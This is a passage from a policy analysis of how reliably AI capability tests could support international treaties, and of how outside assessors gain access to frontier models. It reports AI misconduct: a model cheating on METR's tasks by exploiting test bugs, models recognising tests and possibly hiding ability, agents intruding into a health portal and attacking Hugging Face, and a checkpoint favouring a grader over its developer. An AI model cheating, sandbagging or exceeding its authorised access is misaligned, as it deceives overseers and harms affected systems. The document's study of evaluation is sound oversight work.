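However, a model's awareness that it is being tested weakens some results more than others. A model that detects a test can appear harmless or deliberately fail to break into a network, but it cannot fake a successful break-in. If the tester has set up the network properly, a successful attack is therefore strong evidence of ability, while a failed attack is much weaker evidence of inability.

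Agents that work for hours or days are the hardest systems to test. The tester has to build a realistic environment, pay for a lot of computing, and find experts to do the same work for comparison. AISI's task set includes only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Across the whole set, AISI has timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Agents can also affect each other in ways that a test of one agent cannot reveal. The Panel therefore thinks evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, its environment and its users. A treaty that sets limits for "models" may regulate something narrower than the system that causes the harm.

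### How much depends on the tester

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that one scoring decision can change a result. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

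| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given, and far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because METR had no data on several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the cheating. The upper limit of its range is more than five years of full-time work. METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

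Suppose a treaty restricts models with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. The American government could cite 11.3 hours, the result of the tester's standard method. A rival could cite 270 hours and argue that a model clever enough to steal the answers is more dangerous, not less. Both arguments have some merit. Counting the cheating as failure makes sense if the rule is about a model's ability to do research, because nobody can make a discovery by looking up the answer. But if the rule is about hacking, breaking into the hidden part of a test is quite good evidence of that ability. The states would have to agree on how to count cheating before the test. They would also have to agree on the exact instructions, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats.

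METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This approach is reasonable, but a rival government would notice that part of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested.

Scores can also differ without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the model in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9%, for about $7,000 less, in a set-up with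 features designed by OpenAI, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

Even within the standard set-up, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the tester asked for. With OpenAI's features, it never fell below 96.7%. Such results are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although only the older model's score came from the standard set-up. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

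A state that wanted to restrict Astra could cite its score of 99.9%, and a state that opposed the restriction could cite 62.7%. ARC Prize reports both because the lower score, from the standard set-up, shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the higher one shows what a model can do with its maker's help. For a rule about dangerous abilities, the higher score is the better guide, because a criminal or a hostile government would use whatever set-up worked best. But ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves, so a foreign tester who used that set-up would be relying partly on a company system they could not inspect.

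In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the standard set-up. The test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reported this because it wanted a high score, and the information was useful to everyone. Under a treaty that restricted models that scored above a threshold, developers would want low scores and would have no reason to tell the tester about such settings.

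Mistakes in the test can matter just as much. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026 the research group behind it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The figure rose to 42% after people also checked the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the revision of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

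In the worst case, where every error made the marking software reject a correct answer, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version, and a treaty with a 60% threshold would never have applied to any model. The real effect was smaller. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Faulty tests can therefore still help decide which models deserve attention first, but they are much less useful for a fixed threshold, which depends on the score itself.

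A state that had lost a dispute over the old version of FrontierMath would demand a rescoring, and might ask how many other tests contain undiscovered errors. It could also object that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI states. Other governments can check only the 12 problems that Epoch AI has published, and publishing the rest could contaminate later results. As a reasonable compromise, a treaty could let each side's experts audit a random sample of the problems and then retire those problems.

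### How often a verdict would be wrong

Even a fairly good test can produce many wrong verdicts if few models are dangerous. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that 10% of models cross a threshold, and that a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The second column assumes that some models hide their ability, so the test catches only 40%.

| Out of 1,000 models | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
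|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold and flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Under the threshold but flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Over the threshold but cleared | 20 | 60 |
| Under the threshold and cleared | 810 | 810 |
| Share of flagged models truly over | 47% | 31% |
| Share of cleared models truly over | 2.4% | 6.9% |

With the better test, a treaty that banned every flagged model would ban more models below the threshold than above it. The companies affected would have good grounds to complain, and their governments might leave the agreement. When models hide their ability, the test becomes worse in both respects and misses three times as many dangerous models.

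A second test reduces false alarms. If an independent team retested the 170 flagged models with an equally accurate test, it would confirm 64 of the 80 that were over the threshold and wrongly flag only 9 of the 90 that were not. About 88% of the models flagged twice would then be over the threshold, but the second test would wrongly clear another 16. These figures assume that the two teams make unrelated mistakes. If both used the same faulty questions, or if the model recognised both tests, the second result would add very little.

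As models improve and more of them cross the threshold, a flag would become more reliable and a clearance less reliable, even if the test stayed the same. If half of all models were over the threshold, 89% of those the better test flagged would actually be over it, but so would 18% of those it cleared.

Whatever a test's error rate, states cannot decide where to put the threshold from its scores alone. Epoch AI notes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. To turn a score into a level of risk, someone has to estimate who would misuse the model, what defences they would meet, and how much damage they would do. The EU's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" methods for this, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does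 not define them and that experts have not agreed on any. Nuclear engineers can break an accident down into the failures of known parts and give each a probability, but AI systems operate in too many settings, and fail in too many ways, for anyone to do this with the same confidence.

### Where tests have been informative

Some tests are still useful despite these problems. The best example is the simulated network attack run by the UK's AISI, because the institute has used the same exercise on a series of models. The exercise, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network that the attacker has already entered. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version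 of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

With only ten attempts each, a gap of at least three successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if both versions really succeeded 45% of the time. But AISI had other evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version took over a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never did. AISI also counts how many steps a model completes, which reveals progress that a pass-or-fail result would miss. The earlier version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

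The two results also show why a treaty has to identify the exact version of a model. Anthropic kept the same name from April to May, so a certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered a version that the testers had never seen.

Repeating a test matters most when a model fails. A model that can take over a network 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing this ability drops to about 4%. Running that many is practical for a test like AISI's, although a developer might reasonably ask for a limit on how long testing can delay a release.

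Testers can also state their results in a form that is hard to misuse. For example, AISI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's own. A government could repeat the test or object to one of these conditions. AISI chose the low token limit to make models comparable, and admits that it understates what they can do. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a comparable task length, or "time horizon", for them.

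A treaty could restrict a model only if the whole error range of its test result lies above a threshold, and require another test if only part of the range does. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40. Under a 24-hour threshold, the model would have been tested again, which seems right given how inconclusive METR's figures were.

Trends are more reliable than single scores. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's separate software tasks gave a similar rate of 4.2 months. The estimate is still far from exact. AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months, and the two newest models progressed faster than both trends. But a government that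 doubted one test would find it harder to dismiss rapid progress found by two organisations using different tasks.

### Which obligations tests could support now

How good a test has to be depends on what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold, as with limits on computing power. The table applies to abilities that testers can observe directly, such as attacking a network, and its last column is a judgement.

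| What the treaty would require | What the test must establish | Could current tests support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling other states about a high score | That the model succeeded under stated conditions | Yes |
| A second test, with tighter security in the meantime | That the model may well be over the threshold | Yes, if states agree on the set-up and the number of attempts |
| A delay before publishing the model's weights | That independent testers have both seen the ability | Probably |
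| A permanent ban | That the model is over the threshold and too dangerous to use | No |
| Free release of any model that passes | That nobody can get the ability out of the model | No |

The first two duties would suit states that distrust each other, because neither requires them to accept a disputed result as final. A state that disputes the first result could still agree to the second test, because the second test might prove that state right.

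Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so there is a case for delaying it. AISI describes the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones as preparation time, in which defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A treaty could protect some of that time by requiring developers to wait a fixed number of months before releasing a model's weights after two teams had shown that the model could, for instance, take over a defended network. A mistaken delay would do limited damage because the company could still sell access to the model in the meantime.

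Passing a test should count for much less. In the example above, between 2.4% and 6.9% of the cleared models were over the threshold, and a better set-up can reveal abilities that the original test missed. A clearance should therefore expire after some months, or as soon as the developer changes the model or gives it new tools. States would also need to monitor what happens after release. The Panel suggests collecting incident reports and anonymised data on AI use. It adds that no common standard exists for analysing such data without exposing users, and that developers cannot monitor models that people download. For those models, the test before release may be the last good chance to catch a mistake.

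## Whether outside assessors can get the access they need

Testing can catch a mistake before release only if the developer provides the model in time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, but got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

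### What the developer knows and others do not

A developer designs or chooses most of the tests run on its model and decides which results to publish. The results usually appear in a "system card", a report released with the model, which may include little detail about how the developer got them.

This selection can mislead readers even when every published number is accurately reported. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best score. Suppose all 27 were equally good and luck typically moved a score up or down by 10 points. The best score would be about 20 points above the true figure, and readers would not know that the other 26 versions existed.

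How much an outsider can discover depends on the kind of access they have. Besides the black-box, grey-box and white-box access described earlier, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the company built and tested the model.

| Access | What an assessor can do | What stays hidden |
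|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test questions and try jailbreaks | Many rare failures, and whether the model or a separate filter refused a request |
| White-box | Also use the model's internal numbers to search for weaknesses, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities | What happened during training, and what the company's own tests found |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code and internal test results | How the model behaves now, unless the assessor can also test it |

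Rare failures show why black-box testing is weak. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of finding one, but a service that receives a million prompts a day would fail about ten times daily. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, and so needs far fewer guesses. The tester can also briefly retrain the model to see whether the safeguards had only hidden a dangerous ability.

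*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on any model, and they examine the actual system instead of the company's description of it. But this argument assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, points out that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. One of the main ways to detect evaluation awareness is to read the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", which evaluators can see in full only if the developer shares it. An informative audit therefore requires more access now than it did in 2024.

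Access has also improved. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model that went beyond black-box testing and limited documentation. Since then OpenAI has shown METR a model's raw reasoning, let AISI test models with their cyber safeguards off, and promised source code and saved versions of its models to four research organisations.

But the developer still chooses which outsiders get access, and often what they may ask. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. Other governments would probably want to know this, because it bears on whether the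 next model will do the same.

### Five routes to access

By late 2026, outsiders had four ways to examine a frontier model, and the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, had proposed terms for a stricter one.

| Route | Who may look | At what | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by national institutes | Institutes that the developer agrees to admit | Usually a model shortly before its release | The institute, though it needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model |
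| Embedded evaluators | Organisations that the developer chooses | Training, decisions and staff, much as an employee could | Not yet settled |
| The Forum's conditions | Several independent organisations | Whatever senior risk staff can see, except customers' data | The evaluators, after limited redactions |
| White House accord | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | The company's safety practices | NPR reports no duty or right to publish |
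| European Commission | Its own staff and experts it appoints | Documents and, if necessary, the model and its source code | The Commission, if it protects trade secrets |

Voluntary testing is the most established route to access, but an institute can lose that access quickly. AISI helped to test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model came out in June. According to a *Financial Times* report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in September without giving AISI early access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. The Trump administration's request to keep new models from AISI, since reversed, still stood at the time.

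Embedded evaluators could learn much more. Dario Amodei proposed on 12 September that every frontier company should admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Six days later, Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would watch models in training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

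Watching a model during training matters because a problem can appear and disappear before the final version. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo Research examined saved versions of an OpenAI model that had received no safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an early version followed the grader over the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later one 87% of the time. An evaluator who saw only one version would miss this increase. Apollo fears that further training could then teach a model to hide such behaviour.

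Accenture's independence is doubtful. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture already has a multiyear deal to deploy Anthropic's products, and formed a group of 30,000 people to be trained on Claude as part of it. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluators' work, though AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. With revenue of about $70 billion a year, Accenture can more easily bear the loss of one client than a small non-profit can. But it expects its work with AI partners such as Anthropic to more than double in a year, so it still has a lot to lose.

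On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Independence: an evaluator has no other significant business with the company, and its pay does not depend on what it finds.
- Variety: each company admits several organisations and lets them disagree in public.
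- Openness: evaluators describe their methods and access, can speak directly to the company's board, and publish their findings.
- Protection: the company cannot sue them or cut off their funding for unwelcome results.
- Access: evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition. Few organisations would pass it easily, because the field is small and people with the right skills have often worked with AI companies. METR takes no payment from these companies, but it has disclosed to NPR's readers that free use of their products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Miles Brundage, head of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. That would deal with the worst conflict of interest, since an auditor could not lose the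 next contract by annoying the company.

The third condition also has a weakness, because companies may temporarily redact findings to protect their intellectual property, and the Forum names nobody to settle disputes over what they may withhold. In an agreement between states, a government or a panel that both sides accept could take that role.

The White House accord of 29 September is much less specific. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, and its steps are voluntary. An auditor could assess a company's "safety practices" by reading its procedures and interviewing staff, without testing a model. NPR describes no role for foreign governments, though they might learn something if the auditors publish their findings.

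The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, demand access to the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses, or that answers a request with misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has now sent its first binding requests for information.

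These powers come closest to what a treaty would need, because a public authority decides when to look. But a request for information still relies on the company's own description, so the harder test will come when the Commission asks for access to a model. The powers also apply to models on the European market, so a company could keep its most dangerous model for internal use or for customers elsewhere. Smaller countries could copy the law, but companies might leave their markets rather than give access to a model. The EU can take that risk because it has about 450 million people.

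MINT Research reports that from January 2028 the US state of Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to pay for independent audits and publish summaries. The audits will check whether a company complies with the state's law, which is a narrower question than whether its models are dangerous.

### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government health portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September. By then, 10 to 14 weeks had passed in which the government could have checked what the agent had seen, warned anyone affected and fixed the weakness.

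There were two delays, which need different remedies. From August until 10 September, OpenAI knew about the intrusion but Australia did not. A legal deadline could shorten that gap. For example, companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Under a similar duty to Australia, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion by 5 September at the latest, and possibly a month sooner. But a reporting deadline would not have helped from June to August, when OpenAI did not know either. Shortening that delay would have required someone at OpenAI or the portal to notice the intrusion sooner.

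Fortune (2026) points out that the system worked in the Hugging Face case only because several organisations happened to detect the attack. A government cannot count on that. If a developer noticed half of its agents' intrusions and reported four-fifths of those, the government would hear about 40% of the intrusions and would have no way to tell that any were missing.

OpenAI did come forward, and one case cannot show how often companies stay silent. Still, Australia was better placed than most countries because it belongs to the Network and helped run the hacking tests in the third joint exercise, yet neither gave it a right to see OpenAI's records. A state in this position could ask for the right to give each developer a list of its government's network addresses and have the developer regularly search its agents' logs for them and report any match within days. This would reveal almost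 nothing about how the model works, but it would rely on the developer to keep complete logs and search them honestly, which an auditor could check.

### Why developers and governments keep secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Their training methods are trade secrets, and a model's weights are even more valuable, because a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If ten national institutes each held a copy and each had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be almost 10%.

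Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, because their test questions may contain dangerous information and may lose their value if a developer trains on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore treats the problem as protecting both sides' secrets at once. A government that tests for its own security may have another reason for secrecy, because its questions could show which attacks it fears most.

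National limits on foreign access are harder to get around, because the developer cannot waive them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

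Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique it reviewed had found minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. The government lifted the export restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models.

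For those 18 days, other governments could not tell whether Fable 5 was dangerous or Washington had overreacted, and they had lost the means to find out. As Anthropic describes it, the order covered all foreigners, including AISI's testers, who had examined the same model's safeguards only weeks before. Embedding evaluators would not solve this. Faculty, the part of Accenture that leads the work at Anthropic, began as a London company, and a similar order would shut out any of its staff who are not American.

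An agreement could deal with this in advance. Ghaffary and Eastland describe the June rule as a requirement to get US permission before giving foreigners access, so Washington could have granted that permission for named foreign testers. If states promised to keep such permissions in force during a dispute, outside testers could keep working when other governments most needed them. The United States would probably want to exclude Chinese testers, which limits how much such a promise could help an agreement between the two countries.

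### Testing without handing over the model

One remedy is for assessors to work in a room or on a computer that the developer controls, where they can run their own analyses of the model but cannot take a copy away. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access because it allows almost everything that full access does.

Outside assessors have gained access to sensitive technology in other industries, even across a political divide. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance examined its source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials supervised it and published annual reports. In 2018 the board said that it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, partly because the inspectors struggled to confirm that the code they read matched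 the software running in British networks. The centre shows that a company can let a wary foreign government examine its source code for years, and that the government can still publish criticism. It also shows that inspectors need a way to confirm that the product they examine is the one in use.

Secure enclaves offer a second remedy, in which neither side sees the other's secrets. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

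1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that the enclave will run.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software that is actually running, and each side checks that it matches.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, but those passages may use only approved functions, which cannot send data outside.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
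5. When both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

An early trial of double-blind evaluation in 2024, with AISI and Anthropic, used five sample questions and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In summer 2026, Google DeepMind ran the first such test of a private commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI supplied questions that no model had seen before, on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons. Singapore's institute ran a separate test on content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. However, AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and neither published a safety score, so other governments learned something about the method but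 nothing about the model.

A rival government would not accept this version of the method. AVERI agreed to go ahead even though some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite in a form that others could check. Outsiders also could not rebuild some parts of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. A Chinese evaluator would therefore have to trust Google about a test of Google's model on Google's computers. The test also does not by itself establish that customers use the same model, which was the problem the inspectors had in Banbury.

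Some of these weaknesses look fixable. Trask and colleagues estimate that encryption slows the computing by less than 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the technology. Scale is the larger uncertainty, because the pilot ran on a single chip but the most capable models need many, and nobody has yet shown a double-blind test across a large cluster.

The third remedy, a "zero-knowledge proof", does not require the evaluator to trust the chip or the cloud company. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model and then proves mathematically that a particular answer came from the model with that fingerprint, without revealing the weights. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that they could produce such a proof in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At 15 minutes per answer,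 proving the answers to a 1,000-question test would take more than ten days. The evaluator would also have to show the developer the questions, unless the states combined the proof with some other protection. No government is publicly known to have used a zero-knowledge proof in a safety test of a frontier model.

Enclaves and proofs could both help states check a model that a developer has agreed to submit. But Australia could not have used either to find out what an agent had already done on its health portal. For that, it would have needed OpenAI's records or the portal's own.

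## Whether rival states could trust one assessor

Even if OpenAI had given Australia complete logs of what its agent did on the health portal, the company and the government could have disagreed about what the logs showed, despite being on fairly friendly terms. Rival states would need an assessor whose interpretation of such evidence both would accept.

In 2003 David Cash and seven co-authors published a study of how science influences decisions about the environment and development. They concluded that an assessment is most likely to have an effect if the people it is meant for see it as:

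- Credible: the evidence and arguments meet scientific standards.
- Relevant: it answers a question that decision-makers face, in time for them to use the answer.
- Legitimate: the process is unbiased and treats the values and interests of those affected fairly.

Cash and his co-authors also found that efforts to improve one of these qualities often damage another. A long review makes a report on AI more credible, but by the time it comes out, companies may have replaced the models it describes. If officials help write the report, their governments may see it as more legitimate, but scientists may suspect the officials of softening it. Recommendations make a report more relevant, but a government that dislikes them may stop trusting the science.

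The UN Panel's co-chairs faced this last problem when they briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the Group of 77 and China asked whether the Panel's report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". India endorsed the group's statement but warned the Panel to avoid "policy prescription". Yoshua Bengio sided with India's request, and the Group of 77 got no recommendations.

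### Three designs

The IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel all avoid recommending policies. They differ in most other respects.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | Governments and other organisations nominate them, and an elected bureau chooses | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers. Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
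| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers and the chair | The members |
| Who pays | Governments, through voluntary contributions. Authors work unpaid | Britain commissioned it and shares the secretariat with a Canadian institute | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network |
| How it records disagreement | Standard terms for uncertainty, and notes of other views | The text describes where experts differ | Members may add a dissent at the end, though none did in July |
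| How often it reports | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs in between |
| What it leaves out | Anything outside the outline that governments agree | Since 2026, bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | Military AI |

Governments have the most control over the IPCC and the least over the AI Safety Report. The UN Panel is in between, since governments chose its members but do not approve what they write. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted governments to have a modest channel for guiding the Panel, and that the richer countries opposed any such influence.

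States found it easier to agree that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American ones. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same country or employer. The limit prevents any one company from dominating the Panel, but it does less to curb the influence of interests that the whole industry shares.

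Governments were also wary of the UN, whose agencies compete for money and mandates. Oweke says governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it. The UN's *FAQ* says the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

### How governments approve the IPCC's text

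The IPCC's procedure gives governments a say at almost every stage:

1. Governments agree on an outline and help to nominate authors. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, says the bureau then balances expertise, region, gender and discipline when it chooses among them.
2. The authors write long chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts.
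3. The authors condense the chapters into a summary for policymakers.
4. Delegates meet the authors and go through the summary sentence by sentence. They can propose changes, but the authors can refuse any that contradict the chapters.
5. A sentence passes when no government still objects. If the delegates cannot agree, they may soften it or drop it, or a government may have its objection recorded.

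Delegates can argue over a single word. In Madrid in 1995, they spent hours debating how strongly to describe the human influence on the climate before they settled on "discernible". Because their own delegates had agreed to the wording, governments could not easily dismiss the finding as the work of scientists they didn't know.

Government approval makes a report's findings harder to dispute, but it does not commit governments to endorse the report or act on it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a statement "welcoming" the report.

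Governments can also use the procedure to remove inconvenient material. In Berlin in 2014, they cut graphs showing emissions by countries' income group from a summary, although the graphs stayed in the longer report. This is probably the most relevant warning for AI. The United States and China might both accept a sentence about models in general, but each could object to one that identified its own companies' models as the most dangerous.

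Some of the IPCC's caution comes from its scientists rather than from governments. In 2007 they left the possible acceleration of ice-sheet flow out of their main projections of sea-level rise because they could not yet estimate it well. This made the projections lower than they might otherwise have been, though no delegate had asked for that. A panel of AI scientists could understate a new danger in the same way, even if no government saw its draft.

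Line-by-line approval also takes time and stamina. The approval session for the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report ran two days late, and some delegates from poorer countries had to leave before the end. For AI, the length of the whole cycle would be a bigger problem. An assessment that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took six years would come out in late 2028.

The *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from the University of Oxford, suggested a faster compromise. An advisory council could amend the experts' text by a two-thirds vote and approve the final report by the same majority, noting any dissent. No single state could then hold up the report. But a rival would not have to accept a finding it had voted against, and the two states whose cooperation matters most on frontier AI are also the most likely to be outvoted.

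### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 without a vote. The United States did not object enough to demand one, although it demanded one on another resolution that morning and cast the only vote against it, according to UN records.

By February the United States had hardened its position. When the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts came before the Assembly, it asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

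The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Inquirer reports that she also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

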